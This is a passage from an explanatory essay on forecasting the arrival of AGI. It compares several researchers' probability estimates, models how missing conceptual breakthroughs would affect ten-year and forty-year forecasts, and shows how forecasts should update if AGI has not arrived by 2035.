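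Ord's forecast for transformative AI and Erdil's for the automation of remote work are easier to compare, because AI that could do all remote work would probably speed up science greatly. But Ord thinks a superintelligent system might need six months to twenty years to become competent at some senior jobs, because it would lack practical experience and people's trust. Someone could therefore accept Ord's date and still expect remote work to be automated later.

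### Whether growth runs out first

Much of the disagreement about the next ten years is about what happens before shortages begin to slow AI. According to 80,000 Hours, to keep progress from slowing, AI has to earn enough to pay for the next round of training before companies can no longer afford it, and it has to start contributing to research before they run out of people to hire.

Judging by revenue, the companies are doing well in the first race, but their progress in the second is harder for outsiders to judge. In the dialogue, Kokotajlo proposed a story in six stages and asked the others how each stage would change their probability of AGI by 2027. The table shows their probabilities at the start and after the two most informative stages.

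| What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Millions of people use AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers say it doubles their productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does almost all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's estimate made a large jump in the last row, the fifth of the six stages, because he took that stage to mean that AI was running the whole laboratory, which he thought would already require AGI. He said that if AI were doing only the research, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. Kokotajlo and Cotra thought developers could train an AI specifically for research, which could then help build more general systems.

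According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project now estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies about twice as productive. That resembles the stage in the middle row of the table, which Kokotajlo's story placed in late 2025. But reaching a stage a year late leaves a year less for the remaining ones, so the probabilities in that row would need adjusting.

### Whether an idea is missing

Even if companies can keep expanding, AGI might need an idea that nobody has had yet. Ord distinguishes between improving AI through many small, tested changes, which current models may be able to do, and making rare conceptual advances, which they have not shown they can do. 80,000 Hours is more hopeful because a new source of progress, such as training models to reason, has appeared every year or two, and more fundamental advances, such as deep learning, have arrived roughly once a decade.

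The number of missing ideas matters more for a ten-year forecast than for a forty-year one. Suppose fundamental advances arrive at random, once a decade on average, and each supplies one of the ideas AGI needs.

| Ideas still missing | All found within ten years | All found within forty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 98% |
| 3 | 8% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 37% |

This is generous, because many advances would probably be useful for something else. Still, a person who thinks AGI needs three more ideas can expect it within forty years while dismissing the chance that it arrives in the next few.

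Erdil said he would think less was missing, and would move his forecast substantially towards Cotra's, if an AI trained on some kinds of video game could play a completely new kind reasonably well after about an hour. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, with neutral software, is a step in that direction. It does not meet his test unless we know that the model's training included nothing similar, which outsiders cannot check. 80,000 Hours mentions a model that finished a Pokémon game using only the images on the screen, but people have written a great deal about how to play Pokémon.

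### If 2035 ends without AGI

Suppose that 2035 ends without AGI and that Anna and Mark apply their original forecasts without changing their assumptions.

| | Anna | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI in 2026–2035, as of 2026 | 44% | 70% |
| Chance in 2036–2045, if none before | 44% | 31% |
| Chance by the end of 2065, if none before 2036 | 82% | 67% |

Mark had 30 percentage points of probability left after 2035, and 20 of them fell before the end of 2065. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2035, his probability that it arrives in the remaining thirty years is therefore 20/30, or 67%. Anna's hazard rate never changes, so her probability for the next ten years is the same as it was for the first ten. In 2026 Mark expected AGI sooner than Anna did, but by 2036 he is the more pessimistic of the two.

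Anna gave a 56% chance that ten years would pass without AGI, and Mark gave a 30% chance. That outcome would be only weak evidence about which of them had the better model. If so, someone who trusted them equally in 2026 should trust Anna about twice as much in 2036, at 65% to 35%.

We would learn more from the reason AGI was delayed than from the delay alone. Suppose a forecaster starts, like Erdil, with even odds that more computation and ordinary improvements are enough for AGI. The forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035 if they are enough and investment keeps growing quickly, and a 10% chance if an idea is missing. If investment does keep growing quickly and 2035 ends without AGI, the forecaster should lower the probability that computation and ordinary improvements are enough from 50% to 18%.

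Suppose instead that a financial crisis or a war over Taiwan stops the expansion in 2028, so that AGI had only a 30% chance by 2035 even if no idea was missing. The probability should then fall only to 44%, because scaling would not have been fully tested. Ord's view is close to the first case. He thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs further conceptual breakthroughs.

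If a technology fails to arrive when expected, forecasts of its arrival would also become less precise. Answering a reader's question about its automated-coder forecast, the AI Futures Project said its uncertainty may grow if the event comes to look further off, partly because computation and the research workforce will by then be growing more slowly. Each step of progress would take longer, so the same uncertainty about how many steps remain would span more years.
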